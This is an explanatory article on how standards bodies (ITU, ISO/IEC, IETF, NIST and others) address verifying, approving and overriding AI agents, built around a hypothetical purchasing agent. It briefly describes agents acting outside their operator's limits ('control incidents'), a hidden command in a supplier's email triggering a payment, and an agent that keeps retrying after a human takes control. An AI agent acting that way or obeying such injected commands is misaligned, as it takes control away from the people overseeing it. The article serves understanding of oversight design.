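# Technical standards for overseeing and overriding AI agents

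## What standards bodies do, and what overseeing an agent means

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps towards it and carries them out using tools, online services or other agents. People who use agents to write code, book travel or buy supplies usually do not watch each step. Several standards bodies, which agree and publish technical standards, have therefore begun writing documents on how to identify agents, how people can approve what agents do or stop them, and how to check afterwards what happened. As of October 2026, most of these documents are still drafts.

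### What counts as an agent

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, set up a group in 2026 to do preparatory work for standards on trust in AI agents. The group's terms of reference define an AI agent as "an autonomous software entity that interprets goals, formulates intent, and executes actions". Under the full definition, the agent acts on behalf of users, often by calling external tools, programming interfaces or other agents. Its behaviour comes from model-based reasoning, typically by a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text).

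This is a working definition and may change. The group's first objective is to harmonise terminology, and it has yet to meet. ITU (2026) announced the group on 9 July and planned its first meeting for November in Paris. ITU-T Study Group 17, the ITU's security committee, already quotes the definition in its *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a formal letter of 26 June to another standards body.

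ISO/IEC 22989, an international vocabulary standard, has defined agents more broadly since 2022. According to oneM2M's *Agentic AI*, it counts any automated entity that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and acts in pursuit of its goals. A thermostat arguably meets this definition, but it would not meet the ITU's because it doesn't interpret anything. The ITU also says that an agent acts on a user's behalf, which is more useful for oversight because it means there is a person whose authority the agent uses and who can take that authority back.

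An ordinary chatbot only produces text, so if it recommends the wrong product, nothing happens until a person buys it. An agent can act outside itself, for example by placing the order or moving the money. It also works over many steps, so a misread email at step two can affect every later step, and it often hands part of the work to other agents that its user did not choose and may not know about. ITU-T Study Group 17 gives a related reason for treating agents as a new security problem. In its outline of a planned report on OpenClaw, a software framework for agents, it argues that the move from passive question-answering to tool use breaks the old separation between content, execution, identity and authorisation. For example, a sentence in a supplier's email is content, but it may also work as a command once software can read it and act on it.

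The line between a chatbot and an agent is not sharp. A chatbot that can send a calendar invitation already does some of what an agent does, and the ITU's definition sets no threshold of autonomy.

### An example: the purchasing agent

In a hypothetical example, a company lets a purchasing agent renew its software licences. The agent may spend at most 5,000 euros to renew the licence for a design program. It accepts the vendor's offer of 4,800 euros and passes the payment to a second agent, which belongs to a payment firm and is outside the company's control.

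Even a purchase this small can go wrong when every agent follows its rule. The 4,800 euros may exclude tax, and nobody told the agent whether the limit includes it. Or the payment agent may be slow to confirm, so the purchasing agent sends the request again and the vendor receives two payments of 4,800 euros, each under the limit. The ITU suggests that its group study payments, among other cases, using Mastercard's and Visa's own projects as material.

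### Verifying, approving and overriding

Human oversight is the general term for the ways people monitor an AI system and can intervene in what it does. It covers three tasks that are easy to confuse.

Verification means finding out what an agent is doing or has done. In the purchasing case, someone in the finance department opens the agent's record on Friday and checks which offer it accepted, who gave permission, what the price was, and whether the record matches the bank statement. Staff can also check while the agent is working. Neither kind of check changes anything by itself.

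Approval comes before the action. The agent prepares the renewal, pauses, and asks a manager, who agrees or refuses. The 5,000-euro ceiling is a looser form of approval, in which the company agrees in advance to a class of purchases and the agent makes them without asking. Approval is a weaker check when the manager has less information. If a manager agrees to "Renew design software?" without seeing the price or any mention of the payment firm, it is unclear what they have approved.

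An override is a human act that blocks, changes, halts or takes over an action of a running agent. Suppose the manager notices the second payment of 4,800 euros while it is being sent. She needs a control that works mid-task and that the agent cannot bypass. She also needs the stop to reach the payment firm's agent, which her company does not directly control. If the payment has already settled, an override is too late and she has to ask for a refund.

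A product can offer any one of these without the others, so a supplier that advertises "human oversight" may mean only that it keeps logs. An override is only as quick as the monitoring behind it, because a person cannot halt a payment that nobody has noticed. Approval does not require anyone to act quickly, since the agent waits, but it takes the most human attention.

The ITU groups all of this under human oversight. One of the studies it suggests to its group is an oversight framework with four parts: intervention triggers, escalation criteria, audit-trail requirements and the assignment of accountability. Audit trails support verification, and intervention triggers relate to overrides. In escalation, an agent hands a decision to a human and suspends its own action meanwhile, which usually ends in an approval or a refusal. Accountability is separate and concerns who answers for the result.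 The ITU wants oversight to preserve meaningful human control "without becoming operationally prohibitive at scale". A manager can approve a company's only licence renewal, but not every purchase when its agents make a thousand a day. So far the framework is only an example of what participants might propose, and no one has committed to writing it.

### Who writes standards, and how

The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) defines a standard as a document that specifies requirements, guidelines or characteristics of a product, service, process or system. The Chamber is a business federation that favours voluntary, market-driven standards. Compliance with a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Procedures for developing standards differ between bodies, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* divides them all into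 six broad stages, starting when a body accepts a proposal as necessary and within its scope.

The ITU is a treaty organisation with 194 member states and more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations. Its study groups draft its standards, which are called Recommendations when finished. Governments hold the formal power, but much of the work comes from whoever submits a text. ITU-T's *Globally interoperable digital identity (including humans/enterprise/non-humans i.e. Agentic AI)*, which describes a planned technical report on digital identity for people and agents, lists Broadcom Europe, Soonchunhyang University and the identity division of Thales as supporting members. Study groups can also create focus groups that non-members can join, such as the one on trust in agents. Focus groups prepare material for later standards but cannot approve standards.

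The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national institutes. ISO/IEC (2026), the first set of procedures that the two organisations fully share, gives each country one vote in their joint committees. The countries vote on drafts written by experts whom the national institutes nominate. According to ISO, these experts act independently in the working group and do not represent their countries.

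The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols, is an open community of individuals and has no national votes. In *Handling of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups*, Farrel and Crocker (2014) describe its principle of "rough consensus", under which unanimity is desirable but a looser agreement is enough if it is clear and strong. Working group chairs judge whether the group has reached rough consensus, and their own opinion of a draft carries no special weight.

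An industry consortium is a body that companies form to set their own rules for a technical problem they share. The ICC's example is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which works on ways to show where digital content came from. Two other large bodies, the IEEE and ETSI, fit none of these types exactly. The IEEE is an association of engineers, and ETSI is a European telecommunications institute whose members include companies and public authorities.

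Government institutes publish too. The best known is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI documents are mostly guidance. NIST staff write them, usually with a round of public comment, and outside members don't have to approve them by ballot. The ICC points out that NIST's AI work also follows presidential orders, so its direction can change with the administration.

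Reaching consensus on a standard takes time. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the usual time from proposal to publication at 18 to 36 months and concludes that such procedures cannot keep pace with AI agents. Firms meanwhile turn to faster, unofficial industry frameworks. The ICC accepts that standards-setting is often slow compared with AI, but argues that standards can still respond more readily than regulation. The ITU report also finds that civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to take part, while large technology companies can pay staff to attend. Open participation at the IETF or in a focus group does little to remove these barriers.

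### What the status of a document tells the reader

A reported "new standard" for AI agents may be one engineer's proposal or a text that dozens of countries have voted on, and readers can tell which from the document's status.

At the IETF, everything starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone can write. IETF's *Internet-Drafts* warns that these drafts have "no formal status". Farrel and Crocker explain that the file name of an individual draft normally has the author's surname after the word "draft", while a draft that a working group has adopted has "ietf" in that place, followed by the group's name. A file called draft-smith-agent-payments would therefore be Smith's own idea. When a working group adopts a draft, it agrees to work on the text without necessarily accepting its content, and the IETF may never publish it.

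Internet-Drafts also expire. Each carries a notice, like the one in IETF's *Handling and Adoption of I-Ds by WGs* (2020), that it is valid for at most six months and may be cited only as "work in progress". Drafts by experienced authors expire too. Crocker and Droms's *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (2015) proposed new guidelines for the IETF's own working groups and is now archived as expired. A draft that completes the process becomes an RFC (Request for Comments), which is a permanent publication. An RFC's category still matters, because some RFCs, including Farrel and Crocker's guide, are "Informational" and set no standard.

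At the ITU, a work item is a document that a study group has agreed to develop but has not yet approved. The report on digital identity is a work item with a target date of January 2027. Its status is "under study", so no approved text exists yet. Its type is technical report, so the finished document will describe the problem without setting requirements.

Later in the ITU's process, a study group "determines" a text when it judges the text mature enough to put to the member states, which are consulted before approval. On a faster route, the study group "consents" to the text, and a last call for comments follows. "Agreement" is the step for technical reports and similar papers. After its June 2026 meeting, ITU-T Study Group 17 counted 25 work items on AI agents. It had determined one, a general text on the security of AI systems, and had not approved, consented to or agreed any.

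ISO and IEC have the most formal sequence of stages for developing a standard, and ISO gives each stage a numerical code that also appears in its catalogue. In the table, the rules up to the vote on new work come from ISO/IEC, and the later conditions come from the ISO guide to voting. "Participating members" are the national institutes that have signed up to work actively in the committee.

| Code | Document | Condition for moving on |
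|---|---|---|
| 00 | Preliminary work item (optional) | The committee turns it into a formal proposal within 24 months |
| 10 | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members voting approve, and at least four or five, depending on the committee's size, commit experts |
| 20 | Working draft | The experts in the working group reach consensus |
| 30 | Committee draft | The participating members reach consensus on the technical content |
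| 40 | Draft International Standard | Two-thirds of the participating members vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative |
| 50 | Final draft International Standard | The same thresholds in a last yes-or-no vote |

A project lapses if it has not reached the final-draft stage after 36 months, unless the committee obtains its single extension of up to a year. A committee draft on AI agents may therefore still change a great deal or disappear. All the national members have already voted on a text at code 50.

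Published standards documents differ in whether they require anything. Besides International Standards, ISO publishes technical reports, which only inform, and technical specifications, which it issues for immediate use while a subject is still developing. A full International Standard can also consist of guidance, as ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risk does. ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI, sets requirements that an independent auditor can check. In ISO and IEC texts, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. If a standard says that a purchasing agent "shall" record who approved each payment, an auditor can look for the record and fail the company if it is missing. If the standard says "should", the company can decline to keep the record and still conform.

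What a requirement applies to also matters. The ITU distinguishes standards for an organisation's management from those for assessing a single system, for auditors, and for technical interfaces. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard. The purchasing company's customers can learn from a certificate under it that an auditor has examined the company's roles and risk processes, but not whether anyone has tested that the purchasing agent stops when a manager halts it.

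## Which bodies write standards for AI agents, and what each covers

Several bodies would supply parts of the rules for the software purchase. ISO and IEC write standards for how the company manages its AI. The IETF, the ITU and the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards, work on how the purchasing agent proves what it is and what it may do. When the purchasing agent hands the payment to the payment firm's agent, the two may use a protocol that the Linux Foundation hosts. None of these bodies has authority over the others. Companies already use the Linux Foundation's protocols, but almost all of the ITU's texts on agents are still in preparation.

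### ITU-T Study Group 17

Study Group 17 writes the ITU's security standards, including X.509, the format of the digital certificates that secure websites use. In *Industry Engagement Status by ITU-T SG17*, the group's chair, Taddei (2026), estimates that participants have traditionally been roughly 40% regulators, 40% companies and other non-government members, 15% academics and 5% civil society. Delegates from China, Korea and Japan dominate, and the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada also participate strongly. The EU and its member states are almost absent, as are Western security firms. Taddei has been recruiting companies, and counts Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Thales among the new or newly active members. The December 2025 plenary drew more than 400 participants from 57 countries, a record for the group.

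High attendance does not mean anyone will use the results. One of Taddei's measures of success is that one major jurisdiction, such as the EU, recognises a single Recommendation.

A study group divides its work into "Questions", standing teams with a fixed subject. On 9 April 2026, Study Group 17 created Question 16 (written 16/17) for the security of AI and AI agents. Taddei's slides from March list it among the results of the December plenary, so the April decision probably formalised an earlier agreement. The group also merged Question 3, on managing information security, into Question 10, on identity, and extended Question 7, on application security, to cover AI. A change to Question 8, on cloud computing, is provisional until ITU-T's advisory group considers it in January 2027.

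ITU-T Study Group 17 counted 25 work items on agents after its plenary of 1 to 10 June 2026. Eight were already in development and 17 were new. Question 16 has 15 of the 25, and Question 10 has six. The other four belong to Questions 1, 2 and 7, and cover design methods, mobile networks, public health services and the use of agents to find flaws in applications.

In June the group determined only one text, X.sr-AI, on security requirements for AI systems, which it regards as a foundation for the agent documents. The other seven older items stayed in development. They include X.S-AIA, which is to set security requirements for agents, and XSTR.sem-AIA, on methods for evaluating an agent's security. The plenary only decided to begin work on the 17 new items. The group scheduled short virtual plenaries for 7 October and 9 December 2026 and its next full plenary for 20 to 29 January 2027 in Geneva.

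Ten of the 25 items have names that begin with XSTR, the prefix for technical reports, which set no requirements even when finished. But the planned scopes of two of these reports include "normative" content, which users of the text must follow. One covers cryptographic trust scores that agents exchange, and the other covers a signed declaration of what an agent's operator intends it to do. Presumably either the document type or the wording of the scope will have to change.

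None of the 25 titles mentions human oversight, and neither does the scope of any of the 17 new items. The closest item is XSTR.magAI-behavior, a planned technical report on controls for agents that pursue several objectives at once or behave in ways their developers did not intend. Other items would provide things an override depends on. X.S-AIAI is to define a standard workflow for an agent that calls another agent or a tool, and X.AIA-dii-req is to cover the consistent revocation of agents' credentials across different identity systems. The manager who wants to halt the second payment of 4,800 euros needs both, because her company has to know which outside agent is acting and be able to withdraw its permission. But neither item, as the group describes it, gives her a right to intervene or specifies how fast the agent must obey.

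### The focus group on trust and identity

The ITU's Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (FG-TIDA) prepares material for Study Group 17. It covers trust management and digital identity that works across different systems, for both people and agents, including agents in robots and other physical machines. The ITU treats identity and trust as separate matters. A vendor may know exactly which agent it is dealing with and still have to decide whether, and under what conditions, to let that agent act. Debora Comparin and Amir Banifatemi co-chair the group, and the ITU invites specialists in policy, law and regulation as well as engineers to take part.

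The group has five sets of deliverables: use cases, architectures, trust frameworks, machine-readable policies, and guidelines with metrics. The terms of reference list human oversight as an element of the trust frameworks, which are to define how people and services establish, check and revoke trust in an agent. The group therefore has to deal with oversight in some form, even if nobody takes up the separate study of intervention triggers and escalation that the ITU suggests.

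Three subjects are outside its scope:

- **Agent protocols.** The group can study when a manager should be able to halt a payment, but not design the message that carries her order to the payment firm's agent.
- **AI governance.** This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the suggested studies, which include oversight, escalation and the assignment of accountability, and which describe the first two as "governance structures". The participants will have to decide where technical trust ends and governance begins.
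- **Digital ID and its content.** The ITU considers this a national matter. A government identity card that the manager uses to prove who she is falls outside the group's remit, although the exchange of identity data across borders does not.

Another limit, which may matter more in practice, is the ITU's rule that a focus group should not take up a subject that a study group is already working on. Study Group 17 has 25 items on AI agents under way, and the chairs of the two groups are to settle any overlaps case by case.

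The focus group's first meeting is planned for Paris in November 2026. The next is due to take place in Geneva on 19 January 2027, a day before Study Group 17's plenary opens, so the study group could take up early results at once. The focus group approves its own deliverables by consensus, but only Study Group 17 can turn them into Recommendations.

### Other ITU study groups

Study Group 11 deals with signalling, the messages that networks use to set up and control connections. ITU-T's *LS on the initiation of new Technical Report QSTR.ACC* (2026) announced that the group began a technical report in March on signalling between agents that work together. The outline covers existing agent protocols, the architecture of the signalling and the protocols it might need. The contacts listed for replies have addresses at the Indian government, China Telecom and China Mobile, which suggests that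 network operators and governments are leading the work. The outline has no chapter on human intervention. A network operator might use signalling to cut off a misbehaving agent, but that is cruder than letting the agent's user halt one task.

In November 2025, Study Group 13, which works on future networks, sent a summary of its agent activities to nine other study groups and to the IETF, IEEE, ETSI and SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC (ITU-T, 2025). The recipients included Study Group 20, which covers the Internet of Things and smart cities, where agents may control physical equipment. Another recipient, Study Group 21, covers multimedia and held a 2025 workshop on embodied intelligence, which is AI that acts through a physical body. Study Group 17 plans to consult Study Group 21 on the security of agents in public health services.

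### ISO/IEC JTC 1

ISO and IEC write their information technology standards in a joint committee called JTC 1, and two of its subcommittees matter most for agents.

SC 42 is responsible for AI and wrote the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk guidance ISO/IEC 23894. It mostly writes about AI in general, but its vocabulary defines an agent so broadly that its texts can apply to the purchasing agent even though they weren't written for such agents. Its most direct contribution to override is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, meaning whether a person or another outside party can intervene in how they function.

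SC 27 covers information security and is best known for ISO/IEC 27001, under which companies obtain certificates for how they manage security. The purchasing company could use ISO/IEC 27001 to decide who holds the agent's credentials and who reviews its access. Study Group 17 intends to consult SC 27, too, on agents in public health.

Both subcommittees focus much more on organisations and whole systems than on the messages that agents exchange. They also work slowly. If either started a project on agents in 2026, it could reach its final draft in 2029 and still meet the 36-month limit.

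### The IETF and W3C

The IETF is responsible for many of the protocols that carry agents' traffic. Many of its participants work for network, browser and cloud companies. It tends to give each working group a small problem, so Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication than the number of AI groups would suggest.

One of her examples is the AI Preferences group (AIPREF), which is designing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, such as whether developers may train models on it. A website could attach the statement to a page or put it in robots.txt, the file where sites leave instructions for automated visitors. AIPREF does not try to enforce these preferences or check whether anyone respects them.

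Another group, Web Bot Auth, is working on cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites. This helps the website more than the agent's user. The design program's vendor could check whose software had come to renew the licence, but would need other evidence that a manager had approved the price.

Two other groups that are not specific to AI do more to limit what an agent can do. The OAuth group maintains the standard that lets a person give software access to an account without sharing the password. WIMSE works on identities for running software that calls other software across several systems. Both apply to agents, because an agent acts with a person's authority and calls a chain of services.

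The IETF has also discussed whether it needs a group for communication between agents. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an IETF post giving one participant's own opinions, reports that a side meeting in Montreal drew 125 people in the room and about as many online. The participant sees little need to standardise how people talk to their agents, because each product does this in its own way. But he wants standards for agents that call tools or other agents, because these agents and tools often belong to different organisations.

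He also asks how to keep humans in the loop, giving the example of an agent that books a restaurant table and needs the user to confirm a payment. This is a problem for his division of the work because the confirmation happens in the part he would leave to each product, yet the restaurant's agent has to be able to rely on it. A standard could define the evidence of approval that passes between the two agents without specifying what the user sees on the screen, but that evidence would not show whether the user was asked a clear question.

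The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), whose members are mostly companies, universities and public bodies, writes standards for web pages and browsers. Much of its agent work takes place in community groups, which anyone may join. Their reports are not W3C standards, and W3C would have to take a proposal onto its formal track before it could become one. The AI Agent Protocol Community Group looks at how agents find each other and communicate on the web. Another community group is developing WebMCP, a proposal to let web pages offer their functions directly to an agent, so that the agent would not have to read the page and click buttons as a person does. A user can watch an agent that works inside a browser.

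### IEEE, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC

Volunteers, mostly engineers, write IEEE's standards, either as individuals or for their companies. IEEE began a series on the ethics of autonomous systems well before the current agents existed. The standard most closely related to override is IEEE 7009, published in 2024, which covers fail-safe design, or how an autonomous system should behave when something goes wrong. It applies to software and to machines such as robots and vehicles. A robot can often respond safely by stopping, but the safe state for a half-finished payment is less obvious.

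In 2025, ETSI's technical committee on securing AI published TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. One of its principles is that developers should enable human responsibility for those models and systems. ETSI also has a group on "zero-touch" management, which aims to let telecommunications networks run with as little human intervention as possible. Study Group 13 sent that group its summary of agent work.

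CEN and CENELEC are federations of national standards institutes in Europe. Their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing the harmonised standards that the European Commission requested for the EU's AI Act. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, so JTC 21 has to specify what providers must build to make that possible. Because they support the Act, these standards carry more legal weight than the work of most other bodies in this section. They are not specific to agents, and an agent that renews software licences, for example, would not normally count as high-risk.

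### The OpenID Foundation, the FIDO Alliance and the Linux Foundation

The OpenID Foundation, an industry body whose members are companies and individuals, writes specifications for login and access, many of which build on OAuth. Its AuthZEN working group defines a common way for a service to ask a separate policy system whether to allow an action. The purchasing company could keep the 5,000-euro ceiling in such a system, where the agent cannot change it. The foundation's Shared Signals Framework, final since 2025, lets one organisation notify another that a session or credential is no longer valid. Neither is specific to agents, but the framework addresses a difficulty with overriding them, since a stop has to pass from one company to another.

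The FIDO Alliance is the association of technology and payment companies behind passkeys, a replacement for passwords. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that many sessions at the alliance's 2026 conference were about agents. One speaker, from the identity company iProov, pointed out that an agent may show that its user logged in with a valid passkey even though nobody has verified that the user wanted a particular action. iProov was promoting its own solution, but the problem is real, because a morning login is little evidence that the user wanted a payment made that afternoon. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (2026) describes the work of NIST staff who consider discussion in FIDO about how to tell a person from an agent to be still at an early stage.

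The Linux Foundation, a non-profit funded by companies, hosts open-source projects, including two protocols for AI agents. The AI developer Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Google created Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents pass tasks to each other. Taddei lists both as emerging de facto protocols, meaning that developers use them although no formal body has approved them. The engineers who maintain the projects decide on changes and can publish a new version far faster than ISO or the ITU.

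Both protocols already include provisions for oversight. The MCP specification states that a person "should" always be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool. This is a recommendation, so a product without that option can still conform. A2A includes a request to cancel a task, but the agent receiving it may be unable to comply, for example because a payment has already gone through.

### NIST

In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a programme that NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes in three "pillars":

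1. **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can use in its own standards. It also works with other agencies to maintain US leadership on agents in international bodies.
2. **Community-led protocols.** NIST looks for obstacles that keep agent protocols from working together, while the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects.
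3. **Research.** NIST studies how agents can authenticate themselves, and develops tests of their security.

NIST's initiative is partly industrial policy. NIST argued in its announcement that a lack of confidence in agents could fragment the market and slow adoption, and the programme's page lists "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim. The initiative has no separate pillar for overriding agents.

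NIST spent much of the first half of the year collecting views. In January, it asked for information on threats to AI agents, including the risk that a model does harm without any attacker because it pursues the wrong objective (*CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*). Other topics included ways to constrain and monitor what agents can access. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told its clients that the request also covered human supervision and escalation, which NIST's short list of topics does not mention. CAISI planned listening sessions from April on obstacles to adoption in health care, finance and education. In May, GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reported that a CAISI project was working to reduce those obstacles.

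The most developed work is on identity. In February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds demonstrations with commercial products, published a concept paper on how to identify software agents and authorise their actions. The centre received about 650 replies by email, most with dozens of pages attached. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre begins such a project. More respondents favoured extending existing standards than creating new ones for agents.

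NIST has since published two posts in a series on the subject. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), published in August, covers problems in early deployments, such as people giving agents their own passwords, and the limits of asking a person to approve every step. @IT reports that the post suggests building on existing work such as OAuth, WIMSE and AuthZEN, so NIST is largely trying to apply what the IETF and the OpenID Foundation produce.

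*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a NIST blog post published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for companies and consumers. The principles have no formal standing. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), they would give each agent its own identity, keep its access minimal and revocable, and bring in a person when the stakes rise. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. It plans to end the project with a practice guide with worked examples from its laboratory.

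*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, deals more directly with stopping agents. It lists ten voluntary practices, including mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly, and a check that containment works before the agent resumes. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

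Its central term is the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits or arrangements for human oversight. An unauthorised payment can qualify. But if a hidden command in a supplier's email caused the payment, the agencies treat it as instructed, so it would not count as a control incident. The company would presumably want to stop the agent equally fast in both cases.

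The title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as President Trump ordered federal agencies to do in September. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA hurried to comply. CAISI now appears in documents as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The agencies say an "SI agent" typically consists of at least one generative model and software that gives it tools, which describes many ordinary AI agents.

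NIST also finished guidance in September on protecting access tokens, the short-lived credentials that specify what their bearer may do on a service. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* (2026) reports that the final version adds brief considerations on AI and references to standards for revoking tokens. The guidance stems from a June 2025 presidential order on cybersecurity rather than from the agent initiative, but agents that use cloud services depend on the same tokens.

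CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials at CAISI, NIST's AI centre, will move to the White House and report to its science and cybersecurity chiefs. The White House had not immediately commented. If the report is right, it supports the International Chamber of Commerce's point that NIST's AI work follows the administration's priorities. The identity project may then be more stable than CAISI's work, because another part of NIST runs it.

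### The bodies compared

About half of the documents and activities in the table are specific to agents. If a body's work addresses oversight only indirectly, the table lists its most closely related document or activity.

| Body | Members or participants | Layer | Main or nearest document on oversight or override | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T Study Group 17 | Governments, companies, academics | Security and identity | XSTR.magAI-behavior, on controls over agents' behaviour | Work item, new in June 2026 |
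| FG-TIDA | Open to all experts | Trust and identity | Trust frameworks that include human oversight | Planned deliverable; cannot become a standard without a study group |
| ITU-T Study Group 11 | Governments, companies, academics | Network signalling | QSTR.ACC, on collaboration between agents | Technical report, begun March 2026 |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National institutes | AI management, vocabulary and system properties | ISO/IEC TS 8200, on controllability | Technical specification, published 2024 |
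| ISO/IEC SC 27 | National institutes | Information security | ISO/IEC 27001, on managing security | Published; not specific to AI |
| IETF | Individuals | Internet protocols and credentials | OAuth, for limited and revocable access | Published; extensions in draft |
| W3C | Companies, universities, public bodies | Web pages and browsers | WebMCP, on agents that use web pages | Community group proposal |
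| IEEE | Engineers and companies | Design of autonomous systems | IEEE 7009, on fail-safe design | Published 2024 |
| ETSI | Companies and public authorities | Security of AI systems | TS 104 223, with a principle on human responsibility | Published 2025 |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national institutes | Compliance with the AI Act | Harmonised standards, including on human oversight | In development |
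| OpenID Foundation | Companies and individuals | Login and access | Shared Signals Framework, on withdrawn sessions and credentials | Final since 2025 |
| FIDO Alliance | Technology and payment companies | Authentication of users | Discussion of how to tell people from agents | Early stage |
| Linux Foundation | Companies and open-source developers | Messages between agents and tools | MCP (refusal of tool use) and A2A (cancelling a task) | Published and in use |
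| NIST | None; staff write the texts | Guidance on security and identity | Key practices for incidents, including shutdown | Voluntary guidance, October 2026 |

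## General standards on human oversight, and how far they fit agents

Standards bodies wrote most of their texts on human control before agents became a separate subject, and those texts cover AI systems in general. Work on agents builds on their vocabulary and adopts their assumptions about what a person oversees.

### What makes a system controllable

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification, defines a controller as an authorised human or "another external agent", which may be software, that intervenes in an AI system. ISO/IEC considers controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. A company gains little from assigning someone to watch software that cannot take instructions while it runs.

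A system is controllable if it meets two conditions. It has to show the controller enough of its state to be controlled, and it has to accept and carry out the controller's instructions to change that state. The purchasing agent meets the first condition if the manager can see that it is about to send a second payment of 4,800 euros. It meets the second if it stops when she tells it to, so an agent with a detailed live display but a broken cancel button meets only the first.

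A control point is a place where a controller can act on a system, such as a software function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. The control points that serve one purpose form a "span of control", and an override can fail because the controller uses the wrong ones. If the manager shuts down the purchasing agent after it has handed over the payment, the agent stops but the payment still goes through, because the control point for stopping the payment is now in the payment firm's system. ISO/IEC considers control effective only if it uses the correct span, works as intended and has acceptable side effects.

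ISO/IEC also assumes that an AI system does not control itself. A controllable system has one part that does the AI's work and an external part that controls it. A switch that cuts an agent's access to a payment service is closer to this design than a user typing "stop" into the chat, because the model has to interpret the message, whereas the switch does not depend on the model. TS 8200 allows both methods, since a controller may also use ordinary functions that nobody designed for control.

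### Safe, unsafe and out of control

In TS 8200, a state is a stage of a system's operation. The purchasing agent's states could be comparing offers, waiting for approval, paying and stopped. ISO/IEC recommends that designers choose states that are meaningful to the business, that qualified people can observe and that defined operations can bring about. Each state should also last long enough for someone to test it or act on it. An agent may pass through "paying" in under a second, so a designer could add a ten-minute "payment pending" state to give the manager time to intervene.

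ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. It counts every other state as unsafe, including uncertain ones. Whether the system works as specified is a separate matter. In ISO/IEC's example, a credit assessment system blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the customer will not repay. That failure alone does not make the system unsafe. With agents, it may be more worrying that a system can be unsafe while working exactly as specified, for example by making a duplicate payment.

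The worst case is the "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for instructions or cannot execute them. A broken connection, a lack of computing resources or a security problem can cause it.

A system moves between states because a controller instructs it to, because one of its own rules applies, or because an outside event forces it. If a transition fails, the system can return to its original state and try again, but some side effects are permanent. ISO/IEC raises this mainly for manufacturing, where a machine cannot uncut a piece of metal, but a settled payment or a sent email cannot be undone either.

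ISO/IEC advises designers to list the states a system should be able to reach and to test the transitions to them. It concedes that this list may never be complete for deep learning, the technique behind language models, because nobody can determine all of a model's possible outputs in advance. An agent that combines such a model with dozens of tools presumably has many more states that its designers did not foresee.

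### How control passes to a person and back

A transfer of control changes who holds the control points. It does not require the new controller to use them, so the manager can take over the purchasing agent, look at the payment and decide that it was fine. From the definitions in TS 8200, a complete handover runs as follows:

1. The controller observes the system's state by asking for it, by receiving a signal or by watching what the system does.
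2. She engages, which means that she takes over a set of control points. The system may confirm this. Whoever held those control points before disengages.
3. She gives an instruction if she wants to, and the system moves to the state she has chosen, such as "stopped".
4. She disengages, and the agent or another controller takes over again.

ISO/IEC treats engagement and disengagement as complementary parts of every transfer of control. If the manager engages but the agent does not disengage, she may cancel the payment while the agent keeps retrying it. Returning control to the agent is also risky. If she settles the renewal with the vendor by phone and the agent then resumes its old plan, it will buy the licence a second time. The specification warns of uncertainty on both sides of a transfer and tells designers to remove or reduce it.

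None of this works unless the manager notices that something is wrong. In the typology in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), a human "in the loop" both operates the system and intervenes in it, while a human "on the loop" lets the system operate and only intervenes. The second role requires an operator who is present, has the right credentials and can take over manually at any time. For control from a distance, the typology adds a two-way communication link and information for monitoring. Most overseers of agents are on the loop and at a distance, and they can meet the requirement of presence without paying attention, for example while working across forty browser tabs.

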